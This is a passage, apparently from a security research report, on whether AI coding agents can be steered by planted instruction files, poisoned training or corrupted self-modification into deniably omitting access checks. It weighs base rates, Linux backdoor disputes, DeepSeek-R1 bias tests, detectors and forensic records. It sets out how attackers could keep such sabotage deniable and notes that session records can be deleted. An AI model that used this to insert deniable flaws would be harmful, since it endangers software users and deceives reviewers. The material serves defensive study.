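*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, September 2026) is the study most relevant to the base rate. Roesner and Kohno took experimental coding agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools, and tried to corrupt this process so that later versions of an agent would write flawed code on ordinary tasks. They began with five kinds of flaw and two models, and ran inexpensive trials to decide which combinations to test in a full experiment.

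Two combinations failed because the uncorrupted model already produced the flaw often. On clean tasks, gpt-oss-120b left out an access check in 6 of 10 attempts, and Qwen3.5-397B left out a check on web redirects in 8 of 10. Roesner and Kohno explained that if a corrupted agent later wrote such a flaw, they could not attribute it to the attack. The same high base rate would protect an attacker who wanted to avoid that attribution.

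The access check was also difficult to attack. Qwen3.5-397B left it out in only 1 of 10 clean attempts, so an attack had room to increase the rate. But when Roesner and Kohno collected 40 proposed changes to the agent from each model, none contained the omission. They then abandoned this flaw, so the omission most similar to the unchecked invoice endpoint never reached a full experiment, and the trials don't prove that inducing it is impossible.

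Steering agents to switch off the check on a server's identity worked much better. In the most successful experiments, corrupted agents switched it off in 30 of 30 attempts at ordinary tasks, while agents developed on clean material never did. This flaw is more visible than a missing ownership check because it requires code that disables a protection normally on. An inserted backdoor carried over to ordinary tasks in only one run, where it appeared in 12 of 30 attempts.

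### Reliability and deniability in the measured rates

The table applies the likelihood ratio and the sample-size formula from the theory section to some of these results. The rates are averages over several tasks, so the numbers for any one task could be very different.

| Experiment | Rate of flaws without the influence | Rate with it | Likelihood ratio of one flaw | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
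| Stored preference, ChatGPT, Python | 53.0% | 64.0% | 1.2 | 314 |
| Stored preference, Qwen, Go | 43.9% | 96.5% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Poisoned training, missing input validation | 3.4% | 90.9% | 27 | Fewer than 10 |
| Corrupted agent, server identity check | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | At least about 10 | Fewer than 10 |

The Bochum files don't fit into the table because their effect could have been zero, which no number of runs would confirm.

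Qwen's results in Go come closest to what an attacker would want. With the preference stored, Qwen almost always produced the flaw. Finding it would only raise a 1% suspicion of steering to about 2%, because Qwen also produced vulnerable code in nearly half of its attempts without the preference.

When the assistant rarely produced a flaw on its own, the planted influence had a larger effect, and the flaw was stronger evidence of that influence. A likelihood ratio of 27 would raise a 1% suspicion to about 21%, enough to justify a search for the cause. An instruction that reliably produces a flaw can therefore leave the code deniable only if the assistant often produces that flaw anyway.

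Finding the stored preference would end that deniability, since about 22 runs in total would probably be enough to show its effect. Poisoned training is harder to expose with repeated runs, because an investigator who didn't know the trigger would measure a rate of 5.8%, close to the original model's 3.4%, and could easily conclude that the model was behaving normally.

The attacker has a similar problem with wording. The stored preferences worked because they named an unsafe practice, which also made them easy for a filter to catch. The Bochum files read more like ordinary engineering advice, especially the milder version, which DeepSeek never called an attack. But the files had no measurable effect on security.

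## Three disputes over whether a flaw was deliberate

The deniability claim rests on the assumption that readers can usually tell that inserted malicious code is deliberate, but can't tell whether an omission is. Three disputes over real flaws test that assumption. Two concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and didn't involve AI assistants. In the third, a language model wrote the flawed code, though nobody is known to have instructed it to include the flaw.

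### Two lines in the Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003, Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel's code in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so the project also kept a duplicate in another system, CVS. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), every change to the master copy came with a pointer to the record of its approval. On 5 November, Larry McVoy noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no pointer.

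The change added two lines to a function that programs use to wait for something to happen. They looked like a check that would return an error if a program used a certain combination of options while running as user 0. User 0 is root, the account that can do anything on the machine. A test for root would contain this comparison:

```
current->uid == 0
```

The new code contained this instead:

```
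current->uid = 0
```

In C, two equals signs compare values and one assigns a value. The line therefore made the program run as root instead of testing whether it already was. C also treats the result of this assignment as false, so the function never returned the error that the check seemed meant to produce. Any program that used the right options would gain full control of the machine.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the flaw was deliberate. Several pointed out that typing one equals sign instead of two is a common slip, and one suggested that an exhausted developer with access to the server had skipped the approval process. Others thought no kernel expert would make it. One saw evidence of intent in the brackets around the assignment, which a comparison wouldn't have needed. Another replied that many programmers put brackets around comparisons anyway.

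The best argument from the code itself that the flaw was deliberate was that the check would have been pointless as a comparison. It would have stopped only root from using a harmless combination of options, and nobody could see a reason to do that. But a hurried developer can also write a pointless check, so this makes an honest mistake less likely without ruling it out.

The project's records were more conclusive. The change wasn't in the master copy, which the CVS copy was meant to duplicate. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* adds that the CVS entry falsely named a longtime developer, David Miller, as the author. A tired developer might skip the approval process, but would have no reason to use a colleague's name. The project concluded that someone had broken into the server, and the flaw never reached a release.

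The records showed that the attempt was deliberate, but nobody identified the intruder. Freedom to Tinker's post, written ten years later, describes the attempt as certainly deliberate and the culprit as probably impossible to identify, since many people had the skill and the motive. If the same two lines had gone through normal approval under their author's own name, investigators would have had little evidence of intent besides the code.

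### The University of Minnesota patches, 2020 and 2021

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send Linux kernel developers patches, or proposed changes, that were meant to contain flaws. They wanted to show that such patches could pass review, and wrote a paper about it. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that they sent four patches and that none passed review. One of the four turned out to be valid.

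At least one reviewer seems to have taken the sender for a beginner. The Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux, later investigated. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) says the board's report describes a reviewer who spent time trying to mentor the sender. If so, the deniability claim held for that reviewer, who took a deliberate flaw for an ordinary mistake, even though the patch failed.

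*Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes the opposite mistake, which followed in April 2021. Another Minnesota researcher posted a faulty patch, which two developers questioned and rejected over the next two days. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, knew about the earlier study and accused the researcher of knowingly sending invalid patches as part of an experiment. The researcher replied that the patches were based on the output of a new bug-finding program, and admitted that the program wasn't very accurate. Kroah-Hartman didn't believe this.

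Other evidence seemed to support the accusation. Another developer, Leon Romanovsky, looked at four patches by the same researcher that the project had accepted, and reported that three added security holes. Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to reject future patches from the university by default and prepared to reverse 190 earlier ones. Another 68 needed manual review.

The advisory board then organised a review of the university's past contributions. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that over 80 developers took part. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the board's results for 435 commits:

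| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The second and third rows add up to 64 faulty commits, or about 15% of the total. According to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*, the reviewers found unintentional errors in these commits but no malicious activity.

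The counts alone couldn't have justified that conclusion. Nobody re-examined 435 commits from another university as carefully, so there was no base rate to compare with the 15%. A commenter on LWN's *A statement on the UMN mess* (2021) judged the quality of the UMN commits to be about normal. Even an unusually high rate could have come from inexperience or an unreliable bug-finding program.

Information about the authors was more useful for telling bad faith from error. The board identified who had worked on each research project, and the researchers published a full chronology of the deceptive study with details of the patches they had sent. The university said these were the only such patches. It described the April 2021 patches as unnecessary and poor, but sent in good faith.

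Part of this evidence was testimony from people who had already deceived the reviewers once. The independent re-review could show that 349 commits were correct, but not that the other authors' mistakes were honest. The list of contributors was also incomplete. The university pointed out that the board had missed a visiting student's private email address, which the student had used to send four patches. The project hadn't accepted any of them.

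The board wanted faulty patches removed whatever their cause, so it didn't have to resolve every doubt about intent before repairing the kernel. Intent mattered more for the researchers' reputations. Another developer complained that Kroah-Hartman was still describing the university's commits as "bad faith" in late April, although there had been no deception in 2021, and asked whether the kernel developers also owed an apology. Cook (2021), writing as a board member in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, agreed that the wording should have distinguished intentional flaws from the unintentional ones found during the review.

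The April patches would probably have attracted little attention a year earlier. The reviewers' prior had since changed, so they drew a different conclusion from the same kind of faulty code. One LWN reader accepted that the patches were in good faith but thought them so poor that nobody could have told them from deliberately flawed ones. Deniability can therefore also harm honest developers, because if a deliberate flaw can pass as an accident, someone who makes a real mistake can't use the code to prove it was one.

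### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download. The American security firm CrowdStrike tested whether the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and published the study on 20 November 2025.

The researchers began with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. It told the model to act as a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added a type of customer, a place or group, or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 variants on 50 coding tasks from 10 security categories and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. The additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the code's security.

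Another language model graded the security of each response from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's grades for 85 of the responses. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between variants. Errors could create one only if the grader was harsher on code that mentioned a sensitive group.

With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. It also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

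In a follow-up test, the researchers combined several of these triggers in a longer request to build a web application for Uyghurs. DeepSeek-R1 produced a working application with a sign-up form, securely hashed passwords and a panel for managing accounts. But the application had no code to check whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the management panel and see users' private data.

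This is a large omission, but it is weaker evidence of political bias than the main experiment. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the applications, passwords were hashed insecurely or not at all, but CrowdStrike doesn't report how many applications lacked a login check. For comparison, the researchers requested a football fan club's website and found less serious flaws, but they give no rates. Without the rate of missing login checks for both requests, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio.

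### The choice of the 27.2% figure

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the legal and security site Lawfare, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad result. The 27.2% rate applies to one very specific variant. CrowdStrike didn't publish the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system, and Uren assumed they were less alarming.

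An earlier account of the research partly supports this objection. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which summarises a Washington Post report from September 2025, gives a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control system requests that mention no sensitive place or group. If both accounts draw on the same data, the industrial setting explains 3.8 of the 8.2 percentage points between 19% and 27.2%, and Tibet explains only 4.4.

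Whether the difference looks like chance depends on which rates are compared. In a rough calculation that treats each variant's 250 responses as independent, a gap as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between 22.8% and 27.2% about 26% of the time. If all 120 variants were compared with the unmodified prompt, about six would differ from it at the 5% significance level even if none of the additions had any effect.

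The 27.2% figure is therefore poor evidence by itself. Results for each sensitive group across many settings would be better, but CrowdStrike reports only that they were significant. The Washington Post's figures also include a much larger difference, with 42.1% of responses unsafe when the prompt said that the Islamic State would run the industrial control system. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so the figure may come from only about 100 answers, but even then the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

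### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes the most direct attempt at replication. Four sets of tests, carried out with a collaborator, showed no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. One followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five responses to each. Another replaced the five-point grade with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. The third tested general programming ability, and the last used static analysis, which searches code for known patterns, on 282 samples per condition.

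These tests couldn't rule out an effect as small as the one CrowdStrike reported. With 100 responses per group, instead of the roughly 414 calculated earlier, a test would detect an effect that size only about 28% of the time. The first test was even less sensitive because its grader rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable without any trigger. If a trigger multiplied the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's result, the rate would rise from 85% to about 90%. Detecting that would take nearly 700 responses per group.

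A commenter with web security experience read some of the responses and agreed that the code was that insecure. The two baselines for the same model, 19% and 85%, probably differ because the tasks and grading instructions were different. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no security background and noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, so the two teams may not have measured the same thing.

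*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), a larger study, tested the effect of non-political context. It gave seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, nine coding tasks in neutral wording and in the language of eight industries, such as energy and healthcare. Static analysis flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. No single industry stood out either, but the study could reliably detect only per-industry differences of about nine percentage points or more.

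This suggests that mentioning an industry doesn't generally make code less secure, but it is weak evidence about DeepSeek-R1 or political triggers. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts, and the scanners flagged 6 of its 327 programs. The scanners also missed many flaws. The researchers read 90 programs from categories in which the scanners had found nothing and judged 24 to be vulnerable.

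Neither project tested political triggers on a later DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses, and found similar and often stronger biases. That extends the finding to a related model of the same generation but isn't an independent replication.

### Deliberate training or a side effect

CrowdStrike stressed that it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models specifically to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment instead, a side effect in which training a model to behave differently in one narrow area also makes it behave badly in unrelated ones.

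Chinese regulations require AI services to follow "core socialist values". CrowdStrike hypothesizes that DeepSeek trained the model to comply, and that the model came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" and "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics. When these words appeared in the system prompt, the associations could have made its responses worse in general, including its code, even if no one intended the code to be insecure.

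DeepSeek-R1's refusals are evidence for the first step. It refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, often after planning the code in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any external filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. Training had evidently affected how it responded to the group's name, but that doesn't show that the insecure code had the same cause.

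The Washington Post's sources considered government-directed sabotage a possible explanation. They also suggested that the model might have learned from poorer code associated with places like Tibet, or inferred from a region's reputation as rebellious that it should supply bad code. Negative associations explain the Islamic State result better than Chinese policy alone, because governments and writers around the world condemn the group. Researchers could test this explanation by asking American models to write code for organisations that their training data describes in hostile terms.

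One Slashdot commenter argued that irrelevant detail might also distract a model and lower the quality of its work. But this wouldn't explain why some details had more effect than others. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the most secure code was for American customers, even though those prompts also contained irrelevant detail.

Some readers drew a stronger conclusion than CrowdStrike had. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the flaws came from inherent bias because the model added them only after it had finished reasoning. CrowdStrike's published account describes that sequence for refusals, not for flawed code. Even if the flaws also appeared after the reasoning, that timing wouldn't show whether anyone at DeepSeek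 had wanted them. Congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the study showed the Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security, but Uren thought the technical evidence didn't fully justify that claim.

### What records could settle and rates could not

In both Linux disputes, evidence from outside the code corrected or strengthened what experts had inferred from reading it. The two lines added in 2003 could pass as a typing error until readers considered the missing approval and false name. The April 2021 patches looked malicious to an experienced maintainer, but the history of the research projects pointed to ordinary error. The 2003 case also weakens the assumption that insertions look deliberate, because some readers defended the attacker's added lines as a slip.

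The Minnesota case was unusually easy to investigate because the researchers had planned to publish their deception, whereas a real attacker would have no reason to provide a chronology. The 2003 records are a better guide to what investigators can expect because they proved interference without the culprit's help.

No comparable record is available for DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can measure the model's behaviour using its published weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but these don't include the company's reasons for training it as it did. DeepSeek hadn't responded to the Washington Post's request for comment when the first results appeared. More test responses would give a better estimate of how much the triggers raise the rate of flaws, but either deliberate training or emergent misalignment could produce that rise.

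Researchers could test CrowdStrike's hypothesis by training a similar model on political material that contains no code, then measuring whether the same triggers make the code it writes less secure. If they did, an accidental cause would be more plausible. To establish what happened at DeepSeek, an investigator would still need the company's training data, its internal instructions or testimony from people who worked on the model.

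## Finding missing checks without knowing their cause

The dispute over DeepSeek-R1 was about why a model wrote insecure code. Someone who only wants to protect an application's users can look for missing checks without knowing their cause. Deniability concerns only the cause, so a missing ownership check can be completely deniable and still easy to find. A developer can then fix it by adding the comparison between owner and user.

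Research on repairing missing checks treats their cause as irrelevant. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 46 real access-control flaws from six web applications and had language models fix them. A repair succeeded if it blocked every request that exploited the flaw and allowed every legitimate request. Working in a single exchange, eight models repaired 38% of the flaws on average. Simple aids for applying patches and finding the relevant code raised the average to 66%, and the best coding agent reached 79%. One patch also fixed a second flaw that had gone unnoticed for three years.

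### Why absence is hard to detect

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares two endpoints behind the same login check. One puts a user's search text straight into a database query. The other returns whichever invoice the user requests, without checking who owns it. A scanner can find the first flaw with a single rule for the whole programming language: text from a request must not reach a query in a form that can change the query. No such rule covers the second flaw, because the same code would be correct in an application where all users share the invoices.

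The scanner would also have to establish that no other part of the application restricts users to their own invoices. If it flagged every lookup by invoice number, it would flag a lot of correct code. *Software Vulnerability Analysis Across Programming Language and Program Representation Landscapes* (2025) describes some older tools that look for privileged operations that lack a permission check. That works when the tool can identify which operations are privileged, but reading an invoice is privileged only under the application's own rules.

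Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 access-control flaws disclosed by open-source projects in 2025 or later. Neither found any of the flaws, although Semgrep produced 6,398 other findings.

Testers can look for missing checks without reading the code by sending one user's requests from another user's account and comparing the responses. They need a running copy of the application, an account for every role and a way to reach each situation where a check should apply.

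### Inferring the rule from sibling functions

An application's own code can supply the missing rule if similar functions contain the check. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Group the functions that handle the same type of data, such as those that show, edit and delete an invoice.
2. Record which check each function performs.
3. Flag any function whose check is absent or weaker than its siblings'.
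4. Decide whether the exception is legitimate.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one step in FLINT, a detector published in November. FLINT flags a function as suspect if at least two sibling functions have a stronger check. In a plugin for the messaging platform Mattermost, the functions for deleting and editing a comment checked whether the user owned it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment didn't. Mattermost confirmed the flaw.

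The step contributed little overall. It added one detection in a test with 41 known flaws and none of the 20 newly discovered flaws that FLINT's main method had missed.

Comparing siblings is also less useful against an instruction that affects every new endpoint. A single induced omission would stand out among older, checked endpoints, but if all the invoice endpoints lack the check, comparing them with each other shows no difference. Ordinary flaws can cluster in the same way. Yang and colleagues read the 37 most suspicious siblings of the 41 known flaws and found that 24 repeated the flaw already known in the same file.

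### Having a language model propose the rule

Duarte and colleagues' detector, ABSENTIA, published in October, has a language model work out what each part of the application is supposed to guarantee:

1. Agents map the application's routes, which are the addresses and types of request it accepts, and record the code behind each one.
2. For each route, an agent states the properties it should have, such as "only the account that owns an invoice can read it".
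3. The agent looks for the code that enforces each property.
4. It tries to describe a request that the application would accept but the property forbids. If it succeeds, the route goes to a person for review.

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 known flaws, and for 17 of them it also stopped reporting the flaw once the code had been fixed. An agent using the same model without this procedure found 3. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps and ended the search on its own in 24 of the 30 runs. Making the agent go through the application route by route raised the number of flaws found to 18. Adding the explicit properties and forbidden requests raised it only to 19, but reduced the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

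A second model checked a sample of ABSENTIA's findings against the code and confirmed 51%. In a smaller blind comparison, a security researcher on the ABSENTIA team confirmed 42% and the model confirmed 50%. Users should therefore expect to dismiss about half the reports or slightly more. The median run cost $44. Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, 8 were on routes that an agent had read without reporting the flaw.

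Models overlook these flaws partly because some code looks like a check but doesn't work as one. Yang and colleagues found an example in a business-intelligence platform where users can delete their own access tokens. The code called a permission function to check whether the user could delete the token, but it identified the token's owner as the current user instead of using the stored owner, so the function approved everyone. When the researchers showed the code to a language model and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none.

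FLINT lets the model propose a check but not decide whether it works:

1. The model lists each place where the endpoint uses stored data and quotes any line that seems to restrict access.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, traces whether each value in that line comes from the logged-in user, the request or the stored record.
3. The program tests whether the restriction applies on every path to the data and stops the request when it fails.
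4. If the program can't confirm the restriction, it asks the model for further evidence and tests that too. Without a confirmed restriction, the endpoint stays in the report.

Yang and colleagues used FLINT to find 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 open-source applications, and confirmed each with a working attack. In 40 cases the code had no check, in 41 it checked the wrong object, and in most of the rest it had some other ineffective check. A detector that looked only for complete omissions would have missed nearly two thirds of the flaws.

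The researchers also tested 69 endpoints before and after a known flaw was fixed. The table gives averages per project. The two coding agents used the same model as FLINT.

| Detector | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| The model alone, with FLINT's extract of the code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
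| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |

The general-purpose agents were better than FLINT at telling vulnerable code from fixed code, although Claude Code cost four to five times as much per endpoint. On a separate set of 41 flaws, FLINT identified the right piece of code 28 times, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex CLI. Across five whole applications, FLINT reported a definite problem in 49% of 786 request-handling functions. Of the 24 findings where the model's output acknowledged the problem and described an attack, 8 were real or plausible, 7 had little impact and 9 were wrong.

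These agents did far better than the plain agent that found 3 of 30 flaws. The main reason is probably that Yang and colleagues told their agents which endpoint to examine, while Duarte and colleagues gave theirs whole applications, with a median of 220 routes. The models also differed.

Neither detector uses information about who wrote the code or why, so an accidental omission and an induced one produce the same report if the code is the same. But a planted instruction could also affect the inspection, because an agent searching for flaws might read the same instruction file and accept its advice that checks belong elsewhere. FLINT's design limits this risk. Text that misleads its model can make FLINT miss a use of data, but an invented check has no effect unless the program confirms it. Yang and colleagues gave the program 2,926 false claims about checks, and none of them led it to treat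 a data access known to be unprotected as protected.

A running application can also block forbidden requests before anyone finds the flaw. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that infers an access policy and enforces it. In a small test on two practice applications, the policy was not too strict on any of 13 routes. A standard policy engine blocked the same requests when given the same facts, which suggests the main difficulty is again working out who may do what.

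### What human reviewers notice

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 146 participants, mostly software developers, notice missing validation when reviewing code. Each participant reviewed a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. One version of the change put unvalidated text into a database query. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number.

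Of 80 reviewers, 52 found the database flaw, but only 14 of 66 found the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability. Among reviewers who had missed the flaw in their code, 13 of 28 now found the database flaw and 7 of 52 found the unchecked number. Both flaws were missing validation, but a query assembled from raw text is a well-known warning sign, and the unchecked number had no equivalent. A missing ownership check is more like the unchecked number because it also lacks such a sign.

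*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a second experiment, found a much larger benefit from asking reviewers to focus on security. The number who noticed sensitive data in an error message rose from 1 of 33 to 19 of 41, and the number who noticed a weak hashing method rose from 7 of 33 to 25 of 41. Adding a checklist made no significant difference. In both cases, however, the reviewers could see the faulty line. Reviewers did poorly on the unchecked number even after a warning, which suggests that a reminder helps less when the problem is something missing from the code.

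Both experiments predate today's coding assistants. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) observed 14 professional developers using Gemini CLI on tasks that didn't mention security. None mentioned security in their first request, and only two found a security problem without being told to look. One saw that a profile page trusted a user ID sent in the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The developers chose different tasks and the assistant's code varied, so the study can't provide a reliable detection rate.

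Knowing that AI wrote the code might make reviewers more careful. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. Experiments give less reason for confidence:

- Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners and found that they looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, but no more thoroughly. The study did not measure whether they found the faults.
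- In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), the author's job title influenced reviewers' ratings, but a label disclosing AI use did not.
- Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers. An AI label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex.

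Flaws get through review in practice. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that accepted changes from the coding agent Devin often introduced unsafe file paths and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. The study used Semgrep, which found none of ABSENTIA's 30 flaws, so the study probably overlooked most missing access checks.

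### What happens after a find

Organizations usually respond differently to malware detectors and vulnerability scanners. A malware alert implies that somebody put the code there, so the security team tends to ask how that person got in, what else they changed and whether they have used the access. A vulnerability report describes a weakness and how to fix it, so a developer adds the check, tests it and closes the ticket.

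Two cases from earlier sections fit this pattern. The two lines added to Linux in 2003 led the project to conclude that someone had broken into a server. Moltbook's missing access rules led to a series of repairs within hours, but why they were missing remained unknown. The pattern has exceptions. A scanner may report a hard-coded default secret as an ordinary vulnerability even though it is an insertion. The University of Minnesota's faulty patches prompted a review of 435 commits because its researchers were already under suspicion.

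Software teams also have so many vulnerabilities to handle that they have little time to ask why a check was missing. Liu and colleagues cite 48,185 new public vulnerability records in 2025 and a forecast of about 66,000 for 2026. They also cite an Anthropic project that had disclosed 530 serious vulnerabilities to software maintainers by May 2026, of which 75 had been patched. An attacker may therefore not need an omission that would look accidental if investigated, because an investigation is unlikely.

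### Whether fixing every omission is enough

A team could reasonably treat all missing checks alike. The repair is the same whatever the cause, intent is hard to prove, and investigating it takes time away from fixing other flaws. If the team caught every missing check before release, a planted instruction would only create extra work.

But detectors miss some flaws, and an undiscovered instruction to omit checks keeps producing new ones. Suppose a team writes 20 endpoints a month that need an ownership check, and its assistant leaves out 13% of these checks without being told to. That makes 2.6 omissions a month, compared with 18 under an instruction that works 90% of the time. If a detector finds 19 of every 30 omissions, as ABSENTIA did in its test, it would miss about 11 a year without the instruction and 79 with it. With the instruction, the team would also have fixed about 137 omissions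 over the year without removing the instruction itself.

The figures are illustrative, and the gap depends on how well the instruction works. The files that Santos de Moura and colleagues planted had no measurable effect on security, so a team that never found one might lose very little.

Even when no instruction is involved, fixing only the reported instance can leave related flaws behind. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) identifies Linux fixes that missed the same problem in similar components, and proposes using the pattern of a fix to search for other places that need it. Such a search is worthwhile because a known flaw can recur, as one did in 24 sibling endpoints.

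When a team repairs missing checks, whether the cause will recur matters more than whether it was malicious. If a file advises leaving ownership checks to another component, that advice can cause as many omissions when it is sincere as when an attacker wrote it, and in either case the team can correct the file without accusing anyone. If new code omits the same check several times, the team has good reason to look at what the assistant has been reading.

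If the advice did come from an attacker, correcting the file and the endpoints would not be enough. The attacker might already have read the invoices or changed other parts of the project, and could plant another instruction if they still had access.

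## Tracing a missing check to an instruction

The main objection to the deniability claim is that inducing an omission creates a written record. The unchecked invoice endpoint may look like any other mistake, but someone had to put an instruction where the assistant would read it. An investigator who finds that instruction can measure its effect and look for its author. This works only if the instruction and the session details survive, and even then the instruction may look like honest advice.

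### Records of a coding session

The table lists the records that could connect a missing check to an instruction.

| Record | Who holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file and its change history | The project, and everyone with a full copy of it | Someone rewrites the history, or the text was in a personal file outside the project |
| Session transcript | The developer's computer | Automatic deletion, manual deletion or a setting that stops the assistant from saving it |
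| Prompts and replies on the server | The company that runs the model | The storage period ends, or the customer has a contract under which the company stores nothing |
| The assistant's final message | The developer's computer, and sometimes the commit message | It disappears with the transcript unless someone copies it |
| Mark of AI authorship | The project's change history | The developer turns it off, edits it or removes it |

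The change history of the instruction file is usually the record that lasts longest. It shows which text was in place when the assistant wrote the endpoint and which account added that text. Santos de Moura and colleagues list ways an attacker could plant an instruction, including through a pull request, a project template, an insider or a compromised account. A pull request leaves an account name and often a discussion, but if a developer copied a poisoned template from a forum, the history may show only that developer's name.

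Some instructions are never in the repository. Anthropic's documentation describes a folder in the developer's home directory for personal settings that apply to all their projects. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put the personal instruction file and the project's file into the same message to the model. An investigator who had only the repository would not see the personal file.

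Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session as unencrypted text on the developer's computer, including the contents of files it opened. By default it deletes transcripts after 30 days. A developer can shorten this to one day, stop the recording or erase a project's transcripts with one command. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company's own servers normally keep data for 30 days, or five years for consumers who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing. A missing check can go unnoticed for years, and by then both copies would usually be gone.

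Even a surviving transcript is incomplete. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined the files that OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, leaves on a computer. Transcripts were the richest source, but OpenClaw did not save the full text it had sent to the model. If a person edited an instruction file outside the assistant, the transcript did not show the change. For some models, the transcript contained only the provider's summary of the reasoning. An action that appeared in OpenClaw's separate log but not in the transcript could expose tampering, but OpenClaw deleted log files after 24 hours.

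The assistant's final message may name the instruction file, as Claude Code's often did in the Bochum experiment and OpenCode's rarely did. Part of that explanation can outlast the transcript in the commit message, which assistants often write too. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, found that the typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the typical human one had 10. If the message mentions a project rule about validation, that mention becomes part of the permanent history.

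An investigator also needs to know whether an assistant wrote the endpoint, since an instruction file is irrelevant to code that a person typed. The marks that the Vibe Security Radar relies on can be missing, so Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise AI-written commits without them. Assistants had written 5.9% of the commits in the test. When the best detector flagged a commit as AI-written, it was right at most 33% of the time. A flag therefore raises the odds of AI authorship about eightfold, but a human is still the more likely author. The detector relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, which a developer can easily alter.

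### Invisible characters

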